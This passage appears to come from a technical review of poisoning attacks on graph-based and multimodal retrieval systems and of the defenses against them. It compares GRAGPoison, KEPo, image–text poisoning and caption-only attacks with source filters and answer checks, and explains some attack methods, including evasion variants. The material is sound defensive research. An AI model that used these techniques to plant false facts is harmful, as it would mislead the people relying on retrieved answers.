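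Type rules would mostly catch the attack's links through random entities, but cardinality rules could catch more. The attack tries to add five wrong answers to each question, so a relation that should have one value may have six. In the film example, a rule that a state belongs to only one country would reject the triple that puts Massachusetts in the United Kingdom.

Many relations, however, allow several values. For example, adding a false language to those spoken in a country breaks no rule. About 48% of the WebQSP questions and 29% of the CWQ questions that Zhao and colleagues attacked have more than one correct answer. An attacker who expected a cardinality check could also add one wrong answer instead of five.

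The false function that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added to a company's code graph would probably pass these filters as well, because its name and links were ordinary.

Statistical detectors may not do much better. Zhang and colleagues' attack on embeddings already chose false triples by how plausible the trained model would rate them, which is close to choosing triples that an embedding-based detector would accept. Attackers can also manipulate path evidence. GRAGPoison surrounds a false relation with supporting ones to raise its rank, and these links could also make the relation look better supported to a detector that counts paths.

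An attacker may not need a false fact, and a filter that checks each record for falsehood can't detect an attack without one. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) studies writes that fill up an AI agent's memory so that the right record no longer reaches the model. In one test, for targets above the system's cap, the share of queries in which the right record dropped out of the candidate pool rose from 1.3% at one relation to 50% at 100 or more.

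### Checking triples against outside sources

A false supplier for Tarnfield Foods is consistent with the rest of the graph, so catching it requires outside evidence. Liu and colleagues mention two systems that use such evidence. DeFacto, an early system, looks for web pages that support a triple, and CrossVal compares one graph with a second, human-curated graph.

Language models can now check extracted triples against a source text. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), two models from different developers judged whether each triple was accurate according to a neuroscience textbook. A triple stayed in the graph only if both answered yes, which removed 1,843 of the 8,000 triples.

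This check suits extraction errors, because the textbook is the authority and the model only has to check that the triple matches it. It does not catch poison when the source document is itself false, because a planted triple will agree with the planted page it came from.

The evidence therefore has to come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. *FactNet* (2026) could make such checks easier, since it links Wikidata statements to supporting text from Wikimedia sites in 316 languages. But anyone can edit most of those sites too. Bots also copy data from Wikipedia into Wikidata, so a false statement and the article that seems to confirm it may have the same origin.

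Private facts are easier to check when the original is available. A company can compare its code graph with the code itself to find functions that don't exist. For many other facts, such as an unlisted company's suppliers, there may be no independent record to check against.

### Checks before a fact enters the graph

Most graph-based retrieval systems don't check new facts against stored ones. According to *T-GRAG* (2025), existing GraphRAG systems update a graph by adding new content to the old, without considering how facts change over time. Newer designs, many of them for the long-term memory of AI agents, compare a new fact with stored ones before or soon after saving it.

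This requires a definition of conflict. In *TOKI* (2026), two facts contradict each other if they have the same head and relation but different tails, and the periods in which they are supposed to be true overlap:

h₁ = h₂, r₁ = r₂, t₁ ≠ t₂, V₁ ∩ V₂ ≠ ∅

V₁ and V₂ are the two periods. The facts about Reyes and Marsh conflict if both are chief executive in October 2026, but not if Reyes left in September. Taken literally, the definition would also make two suppliers of the same company conflict, so a system must specify which relations can have only one value. TOKI keeps the winning fact as current and saves the other in an audit record.

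*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests whether a working system detects such conflicts. For each of 100 facts, such as the region where a billing service runs, two writers stored different values, once with a short delay between them and once at the same moment. The system checks for conflicts only in relations marked as single-valued, and only after saving both values, so another agent could read a false one in the meantime.

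*Quipu* (2026) describes a stricter design that tests new facts before the database accepts them. A rule can reject a write or hold it until a person approves it. The system records each rejected write and who attempted it, which would help an administrator notice repeated attacks. A write that involves no type covered by a rule goes through untested, so the owner has to decide in advance which facts to protect.

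### The problem of a newer date

After detecting a conflict, the system has to decide which fact to keep. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) observes that existing memory systems mostly overwrite or re-rank an entry once someone supplies a replacement with a date. An attacker can therefore make such a system list Paul Marsh as chief executive by giving him a start date later than Reyes's.

*MoM* (2026) tests its memory system on updates that arrive in order, where the last write counts as current. It leaves the cases that matter most for poisoning, backdated reports and sources of unequal authority, to future work.

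*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) argues against applying a "newest wins" rule to every update. A new value may replace an old one that was true at the time, correct one that was always wrong, or be true in a different context. Distinguishing these cases helps with honest updates, but an attacker can describe a false value as any of the three, so someone still has to decide whether the description is true.

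Leaving that decision to a language model may favor a well-prepared attacker. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) gives a model the conflicting triples and their source passages. If both seem equally valid, the model should prefer the more specific or credible source. KEPo's forged histories contain many specific details and references to authoritative reports, so the model might well prefer them. If the model classifies the conflict as temporal, it keeps both facts and adds dates, which leaves the forged value looking current.

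An attacker could also avoid an obvious conflict. *PURPOSE* (2026), a paper on text retrieval, describes an attacker who asks a public language model for facts related to the question, then writes poison that doesn't contradict them.

HE reviews a preprint on "write-time conflict governance", a protocol that uses date and confidence to settle conflicts between relations before they enter the graph. HE points out that this and similar methods weigh sources against each other but don't compare the values with an authoritative table. Checking against such a table would have caught HE's forged building-regulation amendments, if someone had kept it up to date with the genuine ones.

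Keeping two dates for each fact makes it easier to recover from an attack. *WorldDB* (2026) stores when a fact is supposed to be true and when the system recorded it. An attacker can invent the first date but shouldn't be able to change the second if the system sets it automatically. After discovering an attack, an administrator could look up what the graph contained before the false fact was added.

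HE recommends admitting documents, including official amendments, only through a logged channel that verifies the sender. This does not check the content, so a false statement from an approved sender still gets in.

### Graphs without a fixed schema

Extracted graphs often lack the schema that these rules depend on. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025), seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed instructions that included no predefined schema to build graphs from articles about children's mental well-being. Microsoft GraphRAG likewise describes relationships in ordinary sentences instead of choosing them from a fixed list.

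Cardinality rules are difficult to apply without fixed relation names. One chunk might produce "Dana Reyes runs Tarnfield Foods" and another "Paul Marsh was appointed to lead Tarnfield Foods". Software that compares relation names would treat these as unrelated facts, so a language model first has to recognize that both concern the same post, and its mistakes carry over to the filter.

*MemGraphRAG* (2026) tries to restore some structure by working out a schema from the text. It holds new triples back until their part of the schema is stable, then checks for conflicts between facts that can't both be true, come from different times, or differ only in how specific they are. This process could reject a triple that names a city as chief executive. But an attacker may have added to the documents the schema comes from, so enough planted text might change what counts as normal.

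Descriptions merged by a language model are also hard to filter, because a validator tests triples rather than sentences. A filter would have to check the individual claims before the model combines them.

### Detectors and poisoning attacks tested separately

Researchers have proposed error detection as a way to protect language models. *ADKGD* (2025), for example, presents its detector partly as a way to keep the knowledge graphs these models use reliable. HE's review also mentions a defense that builds a separate verification graph to find poisoned memories in AI agents.

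The main results on detection and on attacks still come from separate experiments. Liu and colleagues measured how many errors a detector found but did not test whether removing them improved a language model's answers. Zhao and colleagues did measure a model's answers, but used no error detector to protect the graph.

A combined test would be fairly easy to run on Zhao and colleagues' data. The average WebQSP question had about 4,228 triples, and the attacker added at most 20. The detector from the base-rate example would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 211 true triples. If the system deleted everything flagged, a question that depended on a single true triple would lose it 5% of the time. On three of the four systems, the attack left only 4% to 5% more of the WebQSP questions without any correct answer, so by that measure the filter could do about as much harm as the attack.

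## Filtering poison when a graph system answers

Checks on new facts miss many believable falsehoods, and rebuilding an index after an attack is expensive. A system can instead leave the poison in the index and try to block it when someone asks a question. It can do this when it chooses passages, when it collects facts from the graph, or after the model has written an answer.

HE built one defense for each of these points and tested them on the LightRAG system for UK building regulations. The index contained the graph attack's passages for only 72 of the 150 questions. HE ran all eight combinations of the three defenses, from none to all, and asked every question three times under each combination.

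### How the three defenses work

The source filter re-ranks the passages that LightRAG has found. Each passage gets the score

α · similarity + β · trust − γ · outlier

and the 20 best go into the prompt. Trust is 2 if the passage comes from a document on a register of official files and the file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, matches the register. It is −1 if the software can't trace the passage to the register. The outlier value rises if only one of the system's searches finds the passage, or if the passage resembles other candidates closely and has an unusual length or style.

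The graph check uses a table of 145 official requirements. If the minimum stair width is 800 mm in the table but 700 mm in a retrieved relationship, the software removes that relationship from the prompt.

The answer check runs last. It uses a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The model compares each sentence of the answer with the evidence the answer cites. If a sentence lacks support or any evidence contradicts it, the system withholds the answer and tells the user to check the original text.

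### The eight combinations

The attack success rate here is targeted and strict, and the accuracy columns count refusals as wrong.

| Defenses in use | Attack success rate | Refusal rate, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0.0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
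| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0.0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

The source filter undid nearly all the damage from poisoning. With the filter, the poisoned system answered 85.7% of questions correctly, compared with 84% to 90% for the unpoisoned system, depending on which half of the question set it gets. In one defended run, the candidates included about 55 planted passages per poisoned question, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from a planted document. The few attacks that still succeeded probably went through the graph's entity and relationship descriptions, which the filter doesn't cover.

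The filter never assesses whether a passage is true. All the planted files were outside the register, which made them easy to remove.

The graph check had no measurable effect. Adding it to the other combinations changed accuracy on poisoned questions by between −2.8 and +2.8 points, while the undefended system's accuracy varied from 38.9% to 47.2% across three runs. The table of official values covers only about half of the questions. The check also rarely found anything, because the attack's passages dispute where a rule applies instead of stating a different number. The check removes relationships but not passages, so answers still cited about 98% of the planted passages.

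HE tested the defenses only against the graph attack, not the text attack, which had succeeded on more questions. The graph check might have caught more of the text attack, because that attack states false numbers outright, but the planted passages would still have reached the model.

### Why a success rate needs a refusal rate

The answer check cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to 4.6%, which looks like a good result until one counts the refusals. The success rate is a product:

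attack success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of released answers on which the attack worked

With no defense, the attack worked on 34 of 216 answers (15.7%). With the answer check, the system released only 60 answers to poisoned questions, and the attack worked on 10 of them (16.7%). Those 10 were 4.6% of all 216 questions. Refusing 72.2% of the questions at random would have given the attack an expected success rate of 4.4%, slightly lower than with the answer check.

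Refusing can still be the right response, because a builder who gets no answer and opens the official document is better off than one who gets a false stair width. But refusing is useful as a defense only if the system refuses poisoned questions more often than clean ones. Based on HE's totals, the answer check refused about 79% of clean questions, a higher rate than for poisoned ones. The system was right on 46 of the 48 clean questions it did answer, so the check was mostly withholding good answers.

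Before the experiment, HE set a target for each defense of at least halving the attack success rate and bringing it to 10% or less. Six of the seven defended combinations met it, but four of them did so by refusing most questions. With all three defenses on, eleven questions changed from successful attacks to failed ones and none changed the other way (p ≈ 0.0005). Yet the system answered only 16.7% of poisoned questions correctly, compared with 42.1% with no defense, a drop that neither the target nor the significance test measures.

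Accuracy also has to include the refused questions. When only released answers are counted, the system with all three defenses was right on 81.8% of poisoned questions, close to the source filter's 85.7%. HE recommends publishing the refusal rate and clean accuracy next to every attack success rate, and found no reported refusal rate for any of the earlier defenses in the thesis's literature review. Some papers report accuracy under attack, from which a reader can partly infer the refusal rate.

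### Why the answer check refused so much

In the main experiment, the inference model never found a contradiction. The system withheld answers only because the model couldn't confirm a sentence from the cited evidence.

LightRAG's citations were part of the problem because they name whole files, and the official material consisted of only two very long documents. The software therefore compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and withheld almost anything that the evidence didn't state literally. According to HE, the experiment can't show how well such a check would detect poison if it had precise citations.

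Even with more precise citations, the check could pass false answers, because it tests whether the evidence supports an answer, and a planted passage does support the false one. In the runs without the source filter, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The inference model's average confidence was also higher for these answers (0.74) than for the correct ones (0.64). An answer check therefore needs clean evidence, but once another defense has removed the poison, the check has much less to catch.

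This also explains why the defenses worked poorly together. The source filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 points alone, but by only 14.8 points when the answer check was already on, because the system then withheld most of the answers that the filter had corrected. Testing each defense separately would not have revealed this. HE repeated the whole comparison twice after correcting software faults, and the pattern held. Accuracy with the source filter stayed near 84%, while no combination that included the answer check exceeded 15%.

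### The source filter that lost 32 points

On a fully clean index, the main version of the source filter did not change accuracy. The uncertainty allowed a loss of up to 4.64 points, just inside the 5-point limit HE had set. A variant of the filter lowered accuracy by 32 points.

The main version and the variant differed in their outlier values, which depend partly on whether the system's searches agree. A passage in the top ten of one search gets a penalty of 1 if the other search misses it, 0.5 if the other ranks it lower, and 0 otherwise. The main version compared the passage search with LightRAG's local search, which looks for named entities. The variant used global search, which looks for broad themes. The trust score can't explain the difference, because every passage in a clean index comes from a registered document and gets the same score of 2, and adding the same amount to every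 passage doesn't change their order.

HE doesn't give a cause for the loss, but the penalty may explain it. Suppose someone asks for the minimum width of a particular escape stair. The passage search might rank the right table first, while a theme search returns general passages about fire safety. The right table would then get the full penalty and could fall out of the top 20. Two searches that look for different things will often disagree about unpoisoned passages, so their disagreement is a poor sign of poisoning. A plain list of approved documents would avoid this risk, but it couldn't detect odd passages inside registered files.

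### Attackers who know the defenses

HE also included three versions of the poison designed to evade the defenses. The first was meant to look relevant and ordinary to the source filter. The second changed values that the official table didn't cover, which was possible for only 32 of the 72 questions. The third placed the false conclusion beside a sentence that supported it, to get past the answer check.

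None of the versions written to pass a particular defense did better than the ordinary attack. With all three defenses on, this was almost guaranteed, because the source filter removed every planted passage regardless of its wording. With only the answer check on, the version written to pass it got 17 of 213 answers released, compared with 5 for the ordinary attack, but it didn't succeed on any additional questions. The version written for the source filter got 18 released even though that filter was off, so the increase can't be credited to wording designed to pass the answer check.

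These attempts were weak compared with what a determined attacker could do. HE had planned to let the attacker test drafts against the inference model and revise them, but the software never fed the results back. No version targeted the entity and relationship descriptions, which were the only route still open after the source filter.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

The graph check failed partly because it needed an official value to compare with. HoG-GRAG, a defense by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), looks for inconsistencies in the reasoning instead. According to HE, it splits a question that needs several facts into an ordered series of smaller questions. It then monitors each step, or hop, for inconsistencies that poison could have caused and prunes the entities and relations it flags as compromised.

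This design suits attacks such as GRAGPoison, which corrupt one link in a chain. It would split the question of how to mitigate Stuxnet into two: which technique the malware uses, and what mitigates that technique. The first step might return both the real technique and the planted one, making the conflict visible. The second step may look normal because the system is retrieving a true fact about the wrong technique, so a check of only the final answer could easily miss the problem.

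Detecting a conflict doesn't show which side is false, though. GRAGPoison presents its relation as the newer one and adds other relations to support it, so a system that trusts recency or the number of links could prune the true fact. If no clean document covers the subject, there may be no conflict to detect. The method would also have less information to use on questions like HE's, most of which depend on a single provision. HE looked for refusal rates for HoG-GRAG and other defenses but didn't find them, so a low attack success rate for HoG-GRAG would be hard to interpret.

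Some defenses for plain text retrieval don't need to identify which passages are false. HE's review describes one by Xiang and colleagues (2024) that divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, answers the question from each group and combines the answers, so that a few bad passages can't control the result. This would be difficult to apply to an extracted graph, because a description merged from ten sources is a single piece of text, and grouping can't separate a planted source from the other nine.

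### Rewording, perplexity and consistency checks

Simpler defenses have done little against attacks designed for graphs. Rewording the user's question can help when a planted text copies the question's wording to rank well. But local search looks for entities, and a reworded question about Stuxnet still has to mention Stuxnet. Liang and colleagues found that neither rewording the question nor letting the model use its own knowledge stopped GRAGPoison.

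Liang and colleagues also tried to detect false answers by checking whether the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, was consistent, but they report that GRAGPoison remained effective. This is to be expected, because the attack changes a single premise, and sound reasoning from that premise leads to a wrong conclusion without any contradiction.

Chen and colleagues tested three defenses against KEPo, the attack that gives a false claim an invented history. They reworded the question, told the model to ignore instructions in the retrieved material, and scanned that material for suspicious commands. The table shows KEPo's targeted success rates.

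| Defense | Graph-Story | Graph-Medical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| Rewording the question | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Ignoring instructions | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Scanning for commands | 41.0% | 42.9% |

Two of these defenses had little chance of working, because they target text that gives the model instructions, and KEPo's passages read like ordinary history. The results are therefore weak evidence about defenses that look for false content. The success rates without a defense match the paper's figures for global search, so the test seems to have left out local search, where KEPo succeeds on 63% to 70% of the same kinds of question.

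Screening for high perplexity, or surprising text, is no more effective. It missed at least 99.5% of the changes in the attack by Park and colleagues, which alters the links, summaries and numerical scores that a graph system uses for retrieval. The altered summaries are still fluent text from a language model, the added links join entities that plausibly belong together, and the changed scores contain no text to screen. Park and colleagues point out that graph systems don't check these structures when answering because they treat them as internally generated.

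## Poisoned image–text pairs aimed at chosen questions

A captioned picture could be harder to falsify than a paragraph because the photograph and caption often record the same fact. If the caption says a chair is green and the photograph shows a red one, a model that looks at both has a reason to doubt the caption, so an attacker would have to forge both to agree. The opposing view is that a captioned picture gives the attacker another part to tamper with, especially on a site that protects its pictures but lets anyone edit the captions.

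Experiments seem to support both views, largely because the systems tested use pictures and captions differently. Some rank pairs by the picture alone, some also use the caption, and some never show the caption to the model that writes the answer. The attacker needs to control both the part of the pair that determines its ranking and the part the model receives, and these can differ.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang et al., 2022) studies an older threat, poisoning the image–text pairs that an encoder learns from. The attacks below add pairs to the collection the encoder searches, without changing the encoder itself.

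### Moving a picture toward a question

Because the first search in the system that Ha and colleagues attacked looks only at the pictures, the poisoned one has to be closer to the question in the joint embedding than the genuine ones are. An attacker who knows the retriever can start from a suitable picture I and look for an altered version I′ that solves this problem:

maximize cos( f_I(I′), f_T(q) ), subject to ‖I′ − I‖ ≤ ε

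Here f_I and f_T are the image and text encoders, and q is the target question. The first part moves the image's vector closer to the question's. The second limits the total change to ε, so the altered image still looks like the original.

The attacker calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the cosine and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it. If the total change exceeds the limit, the attacker scales it back, then repeats the process. Each change is inconspicuous, but the encoder combines all the pixels, so many small changes can move the vector a long way.

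A small increase in similarity may be enough to rank the poisoned image first. Suppose the best genuine photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the question and the attacker's picture has 0.28. Raising the attacker's score to 0.32 puts that picture first. A smaller ε makes the change to the picture harder to see but limits how much the score can rise.

The calculation requires the retriever's parameters, so an attacker can't run it on a private encoder.

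### MM-PoisonRAG's local attack

The local attack in MM-PoisonRAG adds one false image–text pair for each target question. (The paper's global attack uses the same pictures against many questions.) The attacker picks a wrong answer, writes a caption that supports it and uses an image generator to make a matching picture. For the question about the colors of Branch's chairs, the attacker could add a picture of a chair in a color the company doesn't sell, with a caption saying that it does.

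An attacker with no access to the system makes no further changes and relies on the new picture being relevant enough to rank highly. An attacker who knows the retriever also adjusts the pixels as described above.

Ha and colleagues tested the attack on questions from MultimodalQA and WebQA, two datasets that include questions about pictures. CLIP and OpenCLIP retrieved the image–text pairs, and LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat reranked them and wrote the answers. At its most successful, the attack made the system give the attacker's answer to 56% of the MultimodalQA questions.

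Retrieval can succeed much more often than that. In an ablation, pairs with a false caption and a new picture reached a retrieval recall of 88.8%. If the two figures come from comparable runs, the model gave the attacker's answer in only about 63% of the cases where it received a poisoned pair, so getting the pair retrieved was evidently easier than getting the model to repeat its false claim.

### What happened when only the caption was false

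In the same ablation, Ha and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs to change the picture at all. When they attached the false caption to a blank image, the retriever never returned the pair. This is expected from a search that compares questions only with images, because a blank image resembles no question and the caption doesn't affect the ranking.

Attaching the false caption to the original picture worked better. The system retrieved this pair 43.2% of the time but gave the attacker's answer to only 4.8% of the questions.

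The 43.2% probably arises because the collection now contains the same picture twice, once with its true caption and once with a false one. A search that ignores captions gives both copies the same score, so if it returns only one, it will return the falsely captioned copy about half the time. If this is right, the false caption did not help the copy get retrieved.

The 4.8% is more interesting because even when the system retrieved the poisoned pair, it gave the attacker's answer only about one time in nine. The genuine photograph was still there, presumably showing the right answer, and it seems to have outweighed the false text. This is the best evidence that a second modality protects against poisoning.

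The test may have been small, though. The percentages 88.8, 43.2 and 4.8 are all multiples of 0.8, which would fit a set of 125 questions. In that case, 4.8% would be only six answers.

The ablation also covers only one design, in which the system ranks results by their images and then passes those images to the model. The attacker had to change the image in that design, but might not have to in a system that searches captions or one whose answering model relies more on text.

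### Questions that come with a photograph

Poisoned-MRAG, the attack by Liu and colleagues, targets systems where the user's question includes a picture, such as a tourist's photograph of a tower with the question "When was this built?" This makes the attacker's task easier in one way, because a stored picture can match the user's picture directly.

The attack has two versions:

- **Dirty-label:** the attacker stores the user's own picture with a text that supports the false answer. The picture matches the question almost perfectly without any pixel changes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the retriever. A person who compared the picture with the text could notice that they don't belong together.
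- **Clean-label:** the attacker starts with a picture that does fit the false text and alters it slightly so that its vector moves toward that of the user's picture. This needs access to the retriever, but the stored pair looks consistent.

In the dirty-label version, an attacker can poison a pair without forging a picture. They can pair a real photograph of the tower with accurate text about a different tower, so that only the pairing is false.

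Liu and colleagues inserted five poisoned image–text pairs per target question into a database of 481,782 pairs built from InfoSeek, a set of questions about pictures. The system gave the attacker's answer to up to 98% of the target questions. If the system retrieves five or fewer pairs for a question, all of them can be poisoned, leaving no genuine pair to contradict the attacker's answer.

The assumption about what the attacker knows is also more generous here than in text attacks. Many people will use nearly the same words to ask when a famous tower was built, but each tourist takes a different photograph. Another picture of the tower might work almost as well, particularly one taken from the usual viewpoint, but it wouldn't match as closely as the user's own.

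*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the same general kind of system with a single poisoned sample per target question. Much as in PoisonedRAG, the sample is built to meet one condition for retrieval and another for generation. A later paper describes PoisonedEye's text as an injected instruction, so the picture can help the sample rank while the text can direct the model's answer.

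### An attack through captions alone

In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) change only the text that accompanies images, such as captions, tags and alt text. Their attack suits collections where staff control the images but many people write the descriptions. Their examples are online shops, news archives and scientific image collections.

They assume that the retriever scores a stored pair by combining its two parts:

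score = α · (question–image similarity) + (1 − α) · (question–caption similarity)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Because the picture is fixed, the attacker can raise the score only through the second term. The caption also has to fit the picture well enough to pass a consistency check, so the attacker looks for the text t that solves

maximize ⟨e_q, f_T(t)⟩, subject to ⟨e_img, f_T(t)⟩ ≥ τ

where e_q and e_img are the vectors of the question and the picture, ⟨ , ⟩ is their inner product, and τ is the lowest acceptable similarity between caption and picture. Put less formally, the attacker wants a false caption that is as close as possible to the question without straying too far from the photograph.

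The attacker can't solve this exactly, because a caption has to be readable text and most points in the vector space correspond to no sentence. Instead, the attacker has GPT-4.1 mini write several false captions, discards those that fit the picture badly and keeps the one closest to the question. In one example, the question is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing. The poisoned caption describes them as studs, and the system repeats this.

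Edemacu and Shokri call the attack black-box. The selection step still needs an encoder to measure similarity, but a public encoder may substitute well enough for the target's.

The experiments used 230 questions from MultimodalQA (MMQA) and 2,511 from WebQA, with one poisoned caption added per question. The system retrieved one pair for each MMQA question and two for each WebQA question. The table shows how often it retrieved the genuine evidence before and after the attack, how often it retrieved the poison, and the reported success rates with two answering models.

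| Dataset and retriever | Genuine evidence retrieved | Poison retrieved | Success, BLIP-2 | Success, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, CLIP | 96.5% → 57.4% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MMQA, FLAVA | 69.1% → 44.3% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MMQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% → 55.7% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| MMQA, SigLIP | 15.2% → 1.3% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% → 52.8% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
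| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% → 54.1% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% → 64.8% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% → 14.3% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the user's exact words. When Edemacu and Shokri reworded the MMQA questions, its success rate with CLIP and LLaVA fell from 40.1% to 37.6%.

### Why 91.6% is too high

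The headline success rate of 91.6% comes from SigLIP on MMQA. Before the attack, that retriever found the right evidence for only 15.2% of the questions, which makes it unlikely to be deployed for this task. It also means the poisoned pairs rarely had to outrank the right evidence.

Several of the success rates also exceed the rate at which the system retrieved the poison, which shouldn't be possible if the poison caused the answers. With SigLIP on WebQA, the system retrieved the poison for 11.4% of questions, but the attack was scored as successful on 25.4%. The scoring rule probably explains the gap, because it counts an attack as successful if the model's answer appears anywhere in the poisoned caption, and a caption contains more than the false claim. For example, a model that answered the earrings question with the singer's name would count as deceived.

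Most of the MMQA success rates don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 230, but all of them fit a total of 202. If the calculation left out 28 questions, 91.6% means 185 answers, or about 80% of the full set.

Accuracy is a more reliable measure of the damage because it doesn't depend on the wording of the poisoned caption. With CLIP and LLaVA, the share of correct answers fell from 59.6% to 41.3% on MMQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA. So the attack did harm without altering the pictures, even if its exact success rate is doubtful. But BLIP-2 and LLaVA date from 2023, and a current model might interpret the photograph more accurately.

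### How far the two ablations disagree

Edemacu and Shokri's metadata attack kept the genuine photographs and reached 40.4% on MMQA with CLIP, very similar to the 43.2% that Ha and colleagues found for a false caption on the original picture. Ha and colleagues also found that a false caption achieved nothing with a blank image, but this does not contradict the metadata attack's success, because Edemacu and Shokri never used blank images.

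In other rows, the caption clearly did affect the ranking. With CLIP on WebQA, the system retrieved the poison for 89.1% of questions but had found the genuine evidence for only 66.1% before the attack, a gap that an exact tie between two copies of a picture can't produce.

The scoring formula shows how this could happen. The similarities below are invented.

| Stored pair | Image similarity | Caption similarity | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 0.5 |
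|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pair | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| False caption, genuine picture | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.575 |
| False caption, blank picture | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.150 | 0.500 |

When α is 1, the search ignores captions, so the false caption on the genuine picture ties with the genuine pair, and the one on the blank picture loses. This matches the pattern Ha and colleagues found. When α is 0.5, both poisoned pairs beat the genuine one. With these numbers, the pair with the blank picture beats the genuine pair whenever α is below 0.625.

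Edemacu and Shokri don't report the value of α they used in their experiments, so it's hard to tell how much their result depends on it. Running the same attack at several values would show where changing the caption stops being enough.

The ranking rule doesn't explain the difference in answers. In the MM-PoisonRAG ablation, the false caption produced the attacker's answer about one time in nine when the genuine picture was in the prompt. In the metadata experiment, it seems to have been far more effective. On MMQA with CLIP and LLaVA, the system retrieved the poison for 40.4% of questions, and its accuracy fell by 18.3 points. If those questions were about as hard as the others, the poison changed roughly three quarters of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones.

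Part of this gap arises because one result counts only the attacker's chosen answer, while the other counts any wrong answer. The captions also differed. GPT-4.1 mini had instructions to contradict the truth subtly and sound authoritative, and the selection step favored captions that fit the picture. A false caption that describes most of the photograph correctly may be harder to reject than one written for a different image. Neither paper isolates this effect, so it remains unclear how well a genuine picture protects against a false caption.

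### Changing only the picture

In the reverse case, the answering model never sees a caption. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind GRAGPoison) attacks two such systems. One has a model write a caption for each picture and searches those captions, while the other compares the question with the pictures directly. Both then pass only the top-ranked picture to the answering model.

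Vis-Poison makes a small edit to a genuine photograph. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, the attacker alters the foot in a photograph of a rooster. Most of the picture stays the same, so it still ranks well. An automatic caption will probably mention the rooster but not its toes, so the false detail doesn't appear in the text. The question then directs the answering model to the part the attacker changed.

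A language model that can read pictures writes an editing instruction, an image-editing model changes the photograph, and the language model checks that the result supports the false answer. The first attempt succeeded for 4,416 of 6,046 WebQA questions (73%).

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 of the successful edits in collections of up to 30,000 everyday photographs. The ranges below are for the largest collections, across different retrievers, captioning models and answering models.

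| How the system searches | Poisoned picture ranked first | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic captions | 57.2%–88.0% | 40.2%–65.4% |
| Pictures directly | 66.8%–87.7% | 45.6%–63.9% |

In the last column, an attack succeeds only if the poisoned picture ranked first and the model then gave the chosen wrong answer. The attacker didn't write any text and had no access to the system. The answering models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were much newer than those in the metadata experiment.

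Poisoned pictures often overrode what a model had already learned. When Liang and colleagues added one to questions that a model had answered correctly without a picture, the model gave the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time on average. Relying on the picture may be reasonable when a model is asked to answer from it.

When the system retrieved the edited picture, color changes produced the attacker's answer in 86.9% of cases, and object replacements did so in 83.0%. The rate fell to 58.0% for changes to the number of objects and 53.9% for changes to the layout of a scene. Models are generally worse at counting and spatial reasoning, so they may miss a false count or layout just as they would miss a true one.

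These tests favored the attacker in two ways. The background photographs came from COCO and Flickr30k, general collections of everyday scenes, and the description doesn't mention adding the genuine WebQA pictures. If they were left out, an edited photograph of a rare bird would compete mainly with pictures of streets, kitchens and dogs. In a real encyclopedia, it would also have to outrank the nearly identical original.

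The success rates also exclude questions for which the edit failed. If the attacker had only one attempt per question and the tested questions were typical, the attack would succeed on about 29% to 48% of all questions. An attacker with more time could try again.

Giving the models only one picture also helped the attack, but modestly. In a smaller test of cases where the poison ranked first, giving them the top three pictures lowered the average success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%.

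### Which part must change

Whether an attacker has to falsify both parts of the pair depends on how the system was built, and none of these experiments supports a general rule that they must.

| Work | What decides the ranking | What the answering model reads | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | The picture, then a reranker that sees both parts | Picture and caption | A false caption and a new picture |
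| Liu and colleagues | Picture and text, compared with the user's picture and text | Picture and text | False text, with the user's picture or an altered one |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Picture and caption | Picture and caption | A false caption only |
| Liang and colleagues | The picture, or a caption generated from it | The picture | An altered picture only |

A second modality protects most when the ranking depends on one modality, the answer depends on the other, and the attacker can change only one. An online shop that ranks by photographs and lets outsiders write captions comes close to this. But if outsiders can upload complete listings, they control both the image and the text, and an image generator can now make a picture that fits a false caption in a few seconds.

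### The missing comparison with text passages

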